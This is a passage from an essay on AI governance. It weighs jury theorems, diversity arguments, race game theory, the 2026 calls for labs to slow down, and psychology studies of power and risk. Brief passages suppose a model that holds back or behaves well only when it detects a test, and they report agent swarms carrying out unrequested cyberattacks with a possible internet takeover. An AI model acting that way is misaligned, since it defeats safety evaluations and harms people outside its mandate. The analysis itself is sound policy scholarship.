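Estlund thinks democracy must be more than fair. It must also make better decisions than a coin flip, which would treat everyone equally too. He agrees that giving the right issues to the right experts would improve decisions, but adds, in a passage Brennan quotes, "The trick is knowing, and publicly justifying, which experts to rely on".

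### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet described conditions under which a larger group is more likely to be right by majority vote, with the probability approaching certainty as the group grows. The group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. It has an odd number of members, to avoid ties. Each voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is greater than one half. The voters' errors are independent, so one voter's being wrong doesn't make the others more or less likely to be wrong.

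The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares voters to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. A few tosses may mislead, but many tosses reveal the bias. For a group of n people, each with probability p of being right, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of C(n, k) p<sup>k</sup>(1 − p)<sup>n−k</sup> over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right.

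If nine experts are each right with probability 0.7, and their judgments are independent, the chance that a majority of them are right is about 90%. The table compares them with a large group of citizens who are each barely better than chance.

| Group | Chance that each member is right | Errors | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 experts | 0.70 | Independent | 90% |
| 1,001 citizens | 0.52 | Independent | 90% |
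| 1,001 citizens | 0.48 | Independent | 10% |
| 9 experts | 0.70 | All share one judgement half the time | 80% |
| 1,001 citizens | 0.52 | All share one judgement half the time | 71% |

The citizens match the experts only because there are more of them. But if each citizen's accuracy fell from 0.52 to 0.48, their majority would be wrong nine times in ten, because a large group magnifies whatever tendency its members have. Nobody can tell by introspection whether a public's accuracy is above or below one half, so the theorem is as much an argument against large electorates as for them.

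When all nine experts share one judgement, the group is only as accurate as a single expert. If that happens half the time, their overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.90, or 80%. The same amount of shared judgement lowers the citizens' accuracy more, since in those cases it falls to 52%. Critics of small groups can't treat shared error as a problem only for elites, because citizens who follow the same news also make the same mistakes.

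Secret voting stops voters from copying one another, but it would not make their errors independent, because they may still have seen the same misleading evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give the example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. If you know that a defendant is guilty and that the first ten jurors voted to acquit, you would expect the eleventh to acquit too, because the evidence they all saw must be misleading.

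They prove that in such cases the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading as the group grows. If test results of a certain kind mislead even an ideal reader one time in five, a panel of competent people who rely on them cannot expect to be right more than about 80% of the time, however large the panel is.

Condorcet's conditions of independence and competence are in tension. Making the votes independent requires holding fixed everything that influences several voters at once, including the evidence. But in some cases that evidence misleads nearly everyone, and each voter is then more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replace the assumption that voters are always competent with the weaker one that they tend to be. Under that assumption, large groups are fallible but still do better than small ones.

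That improved theorem still assumes that everyone is equally competent, which is what the debate between experts and publics is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that adding less competent members can make a group worse. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time. With two independent colleagues who are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. If the colleagues are each right only 60% of the time, the majority is right about 79% of the time, and it would be better to let the best person decide alone.

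When a few leaders share the same training, data and incentives, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Nine executives who have read the same internal test report may judge little better than one, and a tenth from a similar background would add almost nothing. Someone with different evidence could help more, even if they were less accurate alone.

Shared incentives are worse than shared data if they push everyone in the same direction. Suppose race pressure left each leader only 40% likely to decide correctly whether to delay a launch. If their errors were otherwise independent, a majority of nine such leaders would be right only about 27% of the time. Only empirical evidence, not the theorem, can show whether race pressure has an effect that large.

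Discussion makes people's errors less independent by giving them common sources, but it also tends to make each person better informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that discussion usually improves competence, though a group can also spread misleading evidence or follow a bad opinion leader. In the example above, if discussion raised each citizen's accuracy from 0.48 to 0.52 and left their errors independent, the majority's accuracy would rise from 10% to 90%.

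### Landemore and the "diversity trumps ability" theorem

Hélène Landemore's *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012) argues that the quality of collective decisions depends more on cognitive diversity, or differences in how people see a problem and look for solutions, than on individual ability. *A review of Landemore's Democratic Reason*, reposted by Equality by Lot (2016), explains that democracy includes everyone, and that inclusion tends to bring in more ways of thinking. Landemore concludes that inclusive deliberation combined with majority rule has an advantage over rule by a few.

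She draws on Hong and Page's 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They asked whether an organisation with 1,000 capable applicants should hire the 20 with the best test scores or 20 chosen at random. The top 20 scorers may think alike and get stuck at the same point.

Their computer simulation placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a search rule made of three numbers, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the points that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its three steps led to an improvement. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, until none could find a higher value.

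With steps of up to 12 places, the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56 and ten random solvers reached 94.53. With steps of up to 20 places, the averages were 93.52 and 96.08. Increasing the groups from 10 to 20 members shrank the random group's advantage, partly because the group of best solvers became more varied.

The accompanying theorem assumes that no solver makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that at least one solver can improve each solution except the best, and that there is a single best solver. Under these assumptions, a large enough group chosen at random from a pool with unlimited copies of each solver beats an equally large group of the individually best solvers.

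A small example in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows why. Three solvers, A, B and C, try to reach the most valuable of four options.

| Starting option | Value | A moves to | B moves to | C moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A is the best individual, averaging 0.75 against 0.69 for each of the others. But if A starts at option 1, it gets stuck at option 2, and so would any number of copies of A. Adding B helps because B moves the group to option 3, from which A can reach the best option. Adding C doesn't help, even though C also differs from A, because C can't make progress from option 2 either.

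The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She first shows that the theorem is wrong as stated, because it fails unless every solution has a different value. She then illustrates the corrected proof with six solvers chosen by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly select every solver at least once, and by assumption all six together always find the best answer. Ten thousand rolls will almost certainly select the best solver at least fifty times, so the "best fifty" are identical copies that all get stuck in the same place, unlike real staff, who differ from one another.

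She also reran the simulation and got the same result. But when she chose groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the typical random group. She concludes that the random groups benefited from randomness rather than diversity, and computer scientists already knew that randomness could improve a search.

Hong and Page partly anticipated the complaint about clones. They call the identical copies an artefact of the simplified, finite version of the theorem, and state that in the general version the best solvers become similar but not necessarily identical. Romaniega cites replies to Thompson by Kuehn (2017) and Singer (2019), and says that replies to her have focused on the simulation. He sides with Thompson and offers a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity, based on assumptions he considers more realistic.

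Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics were wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicates and analyses the models, concludes more cautiously that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

One run that Hong and Page describe supports that caution. The best individual solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so choosing solvers at random sacrificed very little ability. The gap between a specialist in AI testing and a randomly chosen adult is presumably much wider. The solvers were also not experts in the usual sense, because success on one random circle gave them no knowledge they could use on the next.

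*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) also shows that the theorem's assumptions cannot all hold when there are only two options. Somebody must be able to move from the worse option to the better one, but that person would then always find the best answer, and the theorem assumes that nobody does. So the theorem does not apply to a vote on whether to release a model, though it may apply to a search for ways to make the model safer.

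### Is the safety test sound?

Suppose a lab tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the model fails all 50 tasks. The result is reassuring only if the tasks were realistic, the testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, and the model was not holding back. These are questions of fact, so they have correct answers, as Condorcet's jury theorem requires.

Expertise matters a great deal in judging AI safety tests. Someone who has designed such tests knows how they usually fail, while a newcomer may take 50 tests that found no danger as proof of safety. When bad evidence looks convincing to untrained people, the typical citizen can be right less than half the time, and adding more citizens then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The argument for relying on specialists assumes that they are right well over half the time, which only their track record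 can establish.

Brennan's competence principle therefore has some force against a popular vote on the test. Estlund's objection has less force, because asking specialists to check a fact does not give them authority over anyone. But the theory gives no reason to rely on the lab's own specialists alone. If the model behaves well only when it detects a test, the results will mislead everyone who reads them. A second team would need to design its own tasks, not just read the first team's report, to add much new evidence.

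Landemore's argument applies better to designing the tests than to reaching the verdict. Designing a test is an open-ended search, and a laboratory biologist or a fraud investigator may see a route to misuse that AI engineers missed. Like solver B, they help because they know something useful where the engineers are stuck. Members of the public can sometimes do this too, especially when the harm arises from ordinary use they see every day.

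### How much catastrophic risk is worth running?

Suppose a new system has probability p of causing a catastrophe with badness C, and otherwise produces benefits worth B. On a simple expected-value calculation, the system is worth building if (1 − p)B > pC, or equivalently if p < B/(B + C).

Two people may agree that p, the probability of catastrophe, is 5% and still disagree about whether to go ahead. Someone who considers the catastrophe 9 times as bad as the benefits are good would accept a risk of up to 10% and go ahead, while someone who considers it 99 times as bad would accept at most 1% and refuse. Their disagreement is about how to weigh faster cures or higher incomes against the deaths of people who may never receive them, so better safety tests would not settle it. Some people would reject the formula itself because they believe nobody may impose such a risk without consent, whatever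 the expected benefit.

Expertise still matters for estimating p and the factual part of B. Even there, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that averaging estimates leads to the truth only if they are not biased in one direction. If every forecaster in a field underestimates the risk by half, their average will too.

It is less clear what would make someone an expert on the weights. The jury theorem applies to values only if value questions have correct answers that exist before the vote, and philosophers disagree about whether they do. Without such answers, the theorem favours neither side, and even with them, knowing how to train a model gives no obvious advantage in finding them. Hong and Page's theorem also assumes that all the solvers rank solutions the same way, so it cannot show how people who value different things should decide.

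The case for involving the public in the decision about risk therefore depends less on crowds being wise than on the public having to bear the risk. A few leaders who expect unusual wealth or a place in history from a successful launch may accept a gamble that most people would decline. But if the public badly misjudges p, it could choose a course that fails by its own values, so it needs the specialists' estimates before deciding.

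Estimating how dangerous a model is and deciding how much danger to accept are not fully separate decisions. Specialists who check a safety test have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate in order to miss fewer dangers, and that depends on how bad each error would be. A statement that a model is "safe enough" usually combines both decisions but leaves the judgement about acceptable danger unstated.

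### Sharing the decision

Few real institutions are purely expert or popular, and Brennan's model, the American jury, is a mixture. Courts choose potential jurors at random and then remove some for bias or incompetence. Citizens' assemblies also choose their members at random, and in 2026 Landemore co-wrote a proposal for one on AI.

Another arrangement lets experts recommend a release and gives a public body a veto. Suppose the experts and the public body are each right 90% of the time about whether a model is dangerous, and their errors are independent. A dangerous model gets through only if both are wrong, which happens 1% of the time, compared with 10% with one judge alone. But a safe model also gets through less often, 81% of the time instead of 90%. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a catastrophe is far worse than a delay.

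This trade-off stops being worthwhile if the public body is badly informed. If it is right only 10% of the time, as in the table's third row, dangerous and safe models each get through 9% of the time. The veto stops almost everything but hardly reduces the danger. A veto that covered launches but not pauses would at least be less likely to block safety measures.

The public could instead set a threshold that experts apply. An assembly might decide what annual chance of mass deaths is acceptable and what benefits would justify a higher one, and specialists would estimate whether a given model stays within the limit. This follows the division between values and facts more closely than a veto does. It also answers part of Estlund's objection, because the experts would apply a limit they did not choose.

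The weak point of this arrangement is the risk estimate, because an unprecedented catastrophe has no record of past failures to count, unlike a component that engineers have tested thousands of times. Specialists who wanted to launch a model could choose assumptions that put its estimated risk under the limit, and an assembly would struggle to notice. The arrangement would work better if several teams that the lab did not pay made the estimates, and if the assembly saw the range of their answers as well as the average.

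## Models and measurements of competitive races

Race pressure could lead a lab's leaders to accept a risk they have estimated accurately, because they may see little point in waiting if they expect a rival to launch anyway. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this happens.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

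The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. If µ is large, the gaps in capability between teams are usually too big for a team to close by skimping on safety. If µ is close to 0, the team that skimps most wins the race.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

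Suppose there are five teams, µ and e are both 1, nobody knows any team's capability (including their own), and everyone starts at complete safety. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about one point. Because it had only a one-in-five chance of winning, the added danger lowers its chance of winning without a disaster by only a fifth of a point, so every team makes the cut. As safety falls, winning is worth less, because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. Further cuts stop benefiting a team when safety, s, reaches 0.2. In general, s = µ/(en) for n teams, or 1 if µ is at least en.

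The chance of disaster is then 80%. Each team has a 4% chance of building an AI that works, compared with 20% if all five had stayed completely safe. They would all be better off with more safety, but none gains by being careful alone. Every team knows the risk, so a race can be dangerous even if the critics are wrong that rivalry distorts judgement.

The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases, using the paper's formulas with µ = 1.

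| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity between the teams always reduces the risk of disaster. The teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety just enough to keep the second team from competing, so its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader runs a 90% risk of disaster.

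This result counts less against letting rivals inspect each other's labs than it seems to, because it concerns knowledge of capability, not of precautions. The teams in the model cannot make promises or check whether others keep them, so the model leaves out the main benefit of inspection. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can undermine the trust that an agreement needs.

More teams usually mean more danger, which is an awkward result for critics of concentration, and the paper recommends encouraging teams to merge. A single team would have no rival to beat and so no reason to skimp on safety. The pattern reverses in one case, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to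 beat one.

Critics can reply that the number of racers doesn't determine how many people have a say over each one. A single merged project could answer to a legislature, while five separate labs could each answer to one founder. The model gives a reason to want fewer racers but not fewer checks on them. A regulator with authority over every lab could remove much of the pressure to skimp on safety without handing the technology to one company.

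The model also leaves out two dangers of a monopoly. A sole developer could build an AI that works and use it to dominate everyone else. The developer could also underestimate the risk, which the model's teams never do, and have no competitor or outsider to correct the mistake.

Nobody has measured µ or e for real labs, so the percentages are illustrations of how the model works, not forecasts. The model's harshest assumption is that safety only slows a team down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that safety can also help a company compete, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

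If this benefit halved the speed a team gives up for safety, the effect would be the same as doubling µ. In the example with five teams and no information, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. But Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

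Whether an agreement can end a race between labs depends on what each lab would do if it trusted the others to slow down. Suppose two labs each choose between racing and pacing, which means slowing down enough to make their systems safe. The table shows one lab's payoffs in two versions of this game.

| The lab's choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |
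| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival paces. The lab's expected payoff from pacing is 4p. In the stag hunt, its expected payoff from racing is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so the lab should pace if p is above 2/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, its expected payoff from racing is 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p whatever p is, so the lab should never pace, even though both labs would be better off if both paced (4 each) than if both raced (2 each).

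A stag hunt can still end in a race, because two labs that distrust each other will both race. The more a lab gains by racing alone, the more it must trust its rival before it paces. If racing alone had a payoff of 3.5 instead of 3, a lab would need to think its rival 80% likely to pace, up from 67%. Having more rivals also raises the trust required. If one rival racing is enough to ruin the slowdown, and three rivals decide independently, a lab facing the original payoff of 3 needs to think each of them about 87% likely to pace.

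The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that AI is a stag hunt. The name comes from a parable by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave for a hare. For Landemore and Tang, the stag is frontier AI developed slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare is the lead that one lab or country can take by racing ahead. They consider a shared slowdown worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader.

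Landemore and Tang describe two nested races. American labs compete with one another while the United States competes with China, and labs and officials use the Chinese threat as their main argument against binding rules. If the international race ended, the labs would lose their best excuse for the domestic one. Players in a stag hunt need assurance more than coercion, so Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness whom all sides believe. They doubt that evaluators hired by the labs, using risk thresholds set by the labs, could reassure a rival government, and they propose a citizens' assembly as the witness.

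The argument depends on whether a lab or government would rather share a slowdown than be the only one still racing. Public support for a slowdown doesn't settle this, because a lab that secretly plans to race also gains if its rival slows down. It gets 3 instead of 2 in the stag hunt and 5 instead of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, so it would call for restraint in either game. The concessions a lab makes are better evidence of its preference than its public statements.

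The payoffs may also differ between players. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for it to slow down. A slowdown that preserved Anthropic's lead would be worth more to Anthropic than to a company behind it. This makes OpenAI's agreement slightly more informative, though a trailing company could also use the time to catch up.

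The stag hunt is harder to defend as a model of governments. Two days after the labs' leaders called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Someone who believes that will prefer a lone lead to a shared slowdown, and so faces a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei disagrees about the payoffs. In an essay quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage, and compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but preserved each side's deterrent.

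The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That suggests some common interest, but it is weak evidence that either country would slow down, because neither has to give up a lead to report an incident.

Landemore and Tang's conclusion is therefore too general. AI is a stag hunt for leaders who think an uncontrolled race could ruin them too, and a prisoner's dilemma for those who think they could win safely. Evidence about the danger could move leaders from one group to the other.

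Players in a prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation if they meet repeatedly. If one lab's defection would make everyone race in every later round, then with the payoffs above, a lab gains more by continuing to pace when the chance of each further round is above one third. But cooperation requires labs to notice defections, and it fails if the next breakthrough could decide the race permanently. Labs that expect AI to start improving itself rapidly may see the next round as the last.

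### The calls to slow down and the response

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, and Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

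He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. He did not propose to stop training models, but he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman and Musk supported the call the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also promised to admit evaluators, and Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with its own evaluators. Evaluators could provide some of the assurance that labs need to cooperate in a stag hunt, but a lab gives up much less by admitting them than by delaying a model.

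Trump opposed the idea. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports his claim that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". He went further by threatening to use criminal and regulatory power against companies that slowed down, which would penalize the outcome the labs said they wanted.

A lawsuit filed on 18 September added another possible penalty. Four paying AI subscribers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, which they say reduces the value of a subscription, but not to a company slowing down by itself. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on the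 companies' public statements as evidence. Those statements might otherwise have built trust between the labs.

In the stag hunt above, a legal penalty of 0.5 for pacing together would raise the trust needed to choose pacing from 67% to 80%. A penalty of 1 would make racing at least as good as pacing however much the labs trusted each other. Even a small legal risk can therefore prevent an agreement when the labs gain little from cooperating.

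Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption, because such powerful companies could use it to collude. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). The White House Accord later gave the companies revocable permission to meet about safety standards. The legal question was still under debate in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked contributors whether the law should treat a joint slowdown for safety as ordinary cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection.

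Hawley's worry is reasonable, because an agreement to delay a dangerous model looks much like an agreement to delay an expensive improvement. If a law bound every lab, the labs would not need a private agreement. Suppose the law lowered the payoff for racing by 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that raced would then get 3 against a pacing rival and 0 against a racing one, so pacing would be at least as good in both cases. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits on self-improving AI, but he rejected a pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

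### Competition and quality in structural biology

Models can show that competition might reduce care, but measuring the effect requires a field where outsiders can score the quality of the work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and often race to publish first. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which held nearly 150,000 structures by the end of the study period. The database calculates or independently checks measures of how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data, so scientists cannot inflate their scores.

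Hill and Stein estimated each protein's "potential", the number of citations expected from facts known before the project began, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, and the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a typical low-potential structure would be better than about three-quarters of the high-potential ones.

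Hill and Stein tested whether structures of important proteins are lower in quality because those proteins are harder to solve. Controlling for complexity hardly changed the result, but such controls may be incomplete. They therefore also looked at structural genomics groups, whose federally funded scientists aim to map a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with over 80% of other structures. Quality fell more steeply with potential among the scientists who were competing for credit, whereas difficulty alone should have affected both kinds of scientist equally.

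They also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several sciences, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. The protein data lack random assignment, but they show that the effect also appears in real work.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, usually by running a whole new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs, at about $120,000 per structure, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971. Under a wider range of assumptions, the estimate is $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. An AI lab can often repair a faulty model too, but the model may already have caused irreversible harm.

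The scientists' race may also be milder than the AI labs'. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. Their model of scientific races predicts more rushing when first place is worth much more than second, which suggests that an AI lab that expects the winner to take nearly everything would cut more corners than a biologist.

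This study is good evidence that competition makes skilled people less careful over periods of months. The problem came from scientists competing for the same prize, so the study is not evidence against small groups as such. The structural genomics groups worked more carefully because their funders rewarded something other than being first, so their example doesn't show that a monopoly is necessary.

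### Decisions under time pressure

Racing might also affect judgement directly by leaving people too little time to think. Laboratory gambling experiments do not show that haste generally makes people reckless. In *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior* (1981), Ben Zur and Breznitz gave people 8, 16 or 32 seconds to choose between gambles. Those with 8 seconds took less risk and spent more of their time looking at what they could lose.

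Later experiments separated gains from losses. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) found in *Tempus Fugit* that time pressure did not change people's attitude to risk when they could only gain, but made them more cautious when they could only lose. For *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, Kirchler and colleagues (2017) tested more than 1,700 people in three countries, making some answer within 7 seconds and others wait at least 7 or 20 seconds before answering. Contrary to the earlier finding on losses, the hurried group took more risk to avoid them. It also took less risk when pursuing gains, though that result was weaker.

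This disagreement matters for AI because a lab leader may see falling behind as a loss. The 2017 result suggests that haste would make that leader more willing to gamble on an early launch, while the 2013 result suggests that it would make the leader more cautious. The experiments therefore give no firm reason to expect either effect.

The experiments also resemble a company's situation only loosely. A participant with 7 seconds to choose may not have time to compare the odds, which the experimenter has usually supplied. A company with two months has plenty of time to compare odds but may not have time to find out what they are. It may have to drop tests, skip an outside review or launch before engineers have understood a strange result. Participants also decide alone and for small stakes, whereas a company can divide the work and ask for a second opinion.

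Crisis decisions, such as when staff have minutes to shut down a misbehaving system, are more like the laboratory experiments. Most launches are more like the work of the biologists Hill and Stein studied, who had months to work and chose for themselves when to stop. An AI lab's leaders can usually postpone a launch too, if they are willing to let a rival go first.

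## Experiments and field studies on people who hold power

Race pressure can lead a lab leader with sound judgement to rush a launch. The critics' fourth premise is that the leader's judgement also gets worse, partly because of power. Psychologists have tested this by making some people feel powerful, or giving them a little real power, and comparing their choices with other people's. Economists have studied companies and countries whose leaders had unusual freedom to decide.

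### Optimism and risk

In *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking*, the psychologists Anderson and Galinsky (2006) proposed that feeling powerful makes people more optimistic about risks and so more willing to take them. They tested this in five studies of students, described in a university press release carried by Newswise. In some studies they measured how powerful the students felt, and in others they used priming, which prompts people to think about power without giving them any.

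| Study | Source of differences in power | What participants did | Result for those who felt more powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participants' own general sense of power | Estimated the chances of good and bad events in their lives | More optimism, even about avoiding air turbulence |
| 2 | Priming | Estimated dangers such as floods, fires and heart disease | Lower estimates |
| 3 | Priming that participants did not notice | Chose a plan for a car maker that had to close plants | Riskier plans |
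| 4 | Priming | Said how likely they were to have sex without a condom | Less perceived danger and more willingness |
| 5 | How powerful they felt in a mock job negotiation | Negotiated face to face | More disclosure of their own interests |

Optimism about the risks statistically accounted for the link between power and risk-taking, but participants' belief in their own abilities did not. The effects were weaker when powerful participants felt a sense of responsibility.

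The press release applies these findings to heads of state and chief executives, whose decisions are very different from the students' tasks. In the first and last studies, the researchers did not assign power at random, so a cheerful temperament could explain both the sense of power and the optimism. Students in the third and fourth studies lost nothing by giving a bold answer. Taking more risk also does not always mean worse judgement. Anderson points out that negotiators who reveal too little can miss a deal that would benefit both sides, and someone who overestimates the danger of floods becomes more accurate by worrying less.

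Power can also make people cautious. In two experiments reported in *Power, Risk, and the Status Quo* (2007), Maner, Gailliot and colleagues found that being put in a position of power led people with little desire for power to take more risks, but led those with a strong desire for it to take fewer. The second experiment suggested that this caution came from the possibility of losing their position, since it appeared only when they could lose it. When nobody could take their power away, they took more risks, like the other participants.

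By contrast, four studies published by Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky in 2011 found that powerful people in insecure positions preferred gambles to certain outcomes, while those in secure positions did not. The disagreement matters for AI because labs differ in how secure their leaders are. Zuckerberg cannot lose a shareholder vote at Meta, but he could still fall behind a rival, as any lab leader could. "Playing safe" is also ambiguous in a race, because a leader who wants above all to stay in front may see an early launch as the cautious choice.

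### Imagined power and real power

In the most common form of priming, people write about a time when they had power over someone. A comparison group writes about a time when someone had power over them, or about an ordinary day. This method is easy and inexpensive, but it reveals to participants what the experiment is about. They may then behave as they think the researcher expects, which psychologists call a demand effect. For example, someone who has just written about being in charge may rate their own appetite for risk according to how they imagine a boss would feel.

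In *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (2021), Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues compared priming with real power in an online experiment with 1,632 people. Half of the participants did the writing task, and the rest took part in a lottery. Some of the lottery group, the "allocators", divided five tickets among five other people, and each ticket gave its holder a one-in-ten chance of winning a dollar. Allocators could not keep any tickets, so power did not make them richer. "Observers" received the same pay as allocators but could only watch.

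The allocators had little power, but they felt powerful. In an earlier test with 606 people, allocators rated their feeling of power at an average of 5.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.6 for observers. Priming produced a similar gap. Many power studies include this question, but it may reveal the study's purpose to participants, so only half the participants in the main experiment answered it before the risk tasks.

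Everyone then completed three measures of risk-taking:

- **A self-rating.** Participants rated their willingness to take risks from 1 to 7. Their answer did not affect their pay.
- **Ten digital balloons.** Each pump earned a point, worth one cent, and made the balloon more likely to burst. A burst wiped out that balloon's points.
- **A series of 20 choices.** Participants chose between a coin-flip chance of $7 and a certain payment, which rose from nothing to $4.75. Those who held out for a higher certain payment were more willing to gamble. One participant in seven received the result of one of their choices.

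Power raised the average self-rating by 4%, from 4.28 to 4.45. It made no detectable difference in either task with real money. Powerful participants pumped each balloon 0.27 more times, on an average of about 19 pumps, and held out for one cent more in the gamble, but differences that small could easily arise by chance.

The experiment does not establish that power affects only what people say, because the self-ratings rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation and the margins of error on the paid tasks are wide enough to include an effect of roughly that size. It gives firmer evidence that thinking about power, or having a little of it, changes risk-taking very little, if at all.

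The study also tested how easily participants could work out the hypothesis by asking them to pick the relationship under study from a list and state its direction. Among those who were primed and asked how powerful they felt, 46% answered correctly, compared with 7% of those who took part in the lottery and were not asked about feeling powerful. But Khademi and colleagues did not show that this knowledge had inflated earlier results. Power raised self-rated risk-taking by 1% in the condition that revealed least about the hypothesis and by 4% to 6% in the others, and those differences were also within the range of chance.

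Handing out tickets worth ten cents each is very different from running a company, but this limitation applies even more strongly to the older studies that gave participants no power at all. Khademi and colleagues also list several earlier experiments with real consequences, including those of Maner and Jordan, in which power had no overall effect on risk-taking.

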